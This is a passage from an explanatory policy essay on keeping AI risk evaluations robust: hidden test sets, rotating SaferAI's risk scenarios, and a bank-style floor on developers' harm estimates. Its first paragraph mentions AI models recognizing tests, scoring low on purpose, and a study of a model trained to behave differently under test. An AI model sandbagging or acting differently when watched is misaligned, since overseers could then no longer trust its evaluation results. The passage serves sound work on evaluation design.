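Developers cannot train on test questions that are kept hidden from them. Hidden questions also help detect past training on public ones. If an AI model solves 70% of the public tasks but only 45% of equally hard hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set, deliberately or not. But a tester who sends hidden questions to an AI model on the developer's servers gives the developer a copy of them. Secrecy also does not stop an AI model from recognizing a test by its style or from scoring low on purpose. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its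 internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

To rotate scenarios, the method's owner would draw a few each year from a larger pool, so a developer could not prepare for just one kind of attack. The estimates would change from year to year partly because the scenarios had changed. The owner could measure this effect by repeating a few scenarios every year, though developers would learn which ones. Rotation also takes up experts' time. Each scenario in SaferAI's method needs its own table of estimates, and the team had enough human experts for only one of its nine scenarios.

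A conservative floor limits how far a developer's own estimate can fall below a standard one, as the output floor does for banks. Suppose the standard estimate assumes an AI model is at least as capable as the best model anyone can download, and comes to $30 million of added harm. A floor at 70% of that is $21 million, so a developer that lowered its benchmark score to get an estimate of $10 million would still be over a $20 million threshold.

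A developer that had cut the added harm to $10 million with better safeguards would get the same $21 million estimate. SaferAI assumes in its estimates that attackers have full use of an AI model, so a floor calculated that way would remove the reward for making misuse harder. The regulator could allow estimates below the floor when independent testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Testers would then have to decide how many failed attempts are enough.
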